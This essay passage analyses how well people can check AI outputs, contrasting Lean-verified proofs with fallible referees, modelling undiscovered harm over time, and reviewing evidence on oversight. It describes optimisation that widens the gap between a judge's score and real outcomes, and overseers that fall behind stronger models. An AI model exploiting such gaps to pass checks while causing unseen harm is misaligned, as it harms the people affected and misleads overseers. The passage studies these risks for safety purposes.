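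Yudkowsky replies that the most important outputs won't be checkable. In *AGI Ruin*, he means plans powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI system, which he argues would have to rely on facts that people don't know. He may be right about such plans, but most requests to AI systems are nothing like them. A more ordinary problem is that a quick check usually covers only part of what matters. For example, checking the timetable for collisions won't reveal that it leaves a village without a train to the hospital.

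Mathematics contains both extremes. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A confident tone does not affect the result. An ordinary written proof needs an expert reader, who can miss a gap in the argument.

The difference becomes very large when a system makes many attempts. Suppose a model finds a valid proof of some theorem in one attempt out of 10,000. In 50,000 attempts, it will produce about five valid proofs. If each attempt is in Lean, the checker accepts only those five. If the proofs are in ordinary prose and a referee wrongly accepts 1% of the invalid ones, she passes about 500 invalid proofs along with the five valid ones. In the selection model, the formal checker has an error of nearly 0, so more attempts only help. With the same search, the referee's approval is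 almost worthless because only about 1% of the proofs she accepts are valid, even though she judges 99% of the attempts correctly.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model that it had not released. Many of them include proofs in Lean, which let a reader rule out a faulty step without judging the argument. OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors, so a mathematician who wants to rely on one of those has to follow the argument herself. The manuscripts without Lean proofs may look just as convincing as the ones with them.

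Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the theorem the mathematician meant. If the statement accidentally contains contradictory assumptions, anything follows from them, and Lean will accept a proof of a false or meaningless claim. But reading a short statement is far easier than reading a hundred pages of argument. Harm has no equivalent of Lean, because nobody can define formally what it means for a toddler or a pensioner to be worse off.

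Another reason for optimism is that many outcomes do become known eventually. The toddler's father learns about the overdose within days. If a system makes $r$ harmful decisions a day and each comes to light after $t$ days, the number still undiscovered settles at

$$\text{undiscovered}=r\times t$$

With ten harmful decisions a day, the backlog reaches 70 if the harm shows after a week and 36,500 if it takes ten years. In both cases it then stops growing, provided that $r$ stays the same and somebody connects the harm with the decision. The second condition is harder to meet, because a patient who falls ill ten years after bad advice may not remember the advice. If nobody makes the connection, the backlog grows for as long as people use the system.

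Delay also limits what anyone can do with the discovery. By the time a developer learns that its model made a harmful decision ten years ago, it will have replaced that model many times. The information can still help with the next model, if that model makes the same kind of mistake.

### How far the evidence reaches

The best-supported claim is that the gap gets larger in each case. Several experiments found that optimising hard for a score widens the gap between the score and the judgement it stands for, and there is a simple mathematical reason for this. However, those experiments used another model as the judge and did not measure the eventual outcome for a person. They varied the amount of optimisation, the data and the size of the models, but never compared a domain where people can check the results with one where they can't.

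The evidence is mixed on whether people find fewer harmful cases. In games, a fixed overseer does worse against stronger models, but an overseer that improves at the same rate as the models often does better. Formal checking can remove one kind of error almost completely. Real overseers will probably fall between these cases, depending on the task and how much developers spend on checking.

Nobody has good evidence that harmful cases that look harmless are becoming more frequent. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the rated Claude data, but the rise has several possible explanations, and the ratings didn't measure actual harm. Such cases could even become rarer, since a wider search in the selection model made harmful choices less frequent when the errors were independent. But people could still suffer more harm at a lower rate if they relied on AI for more decisions.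 If the share of a system's decisions that cause harm people missed when approving them halves, but people rely on it for ten times as many decisions, the number of these harmful decisions grows fivefold.
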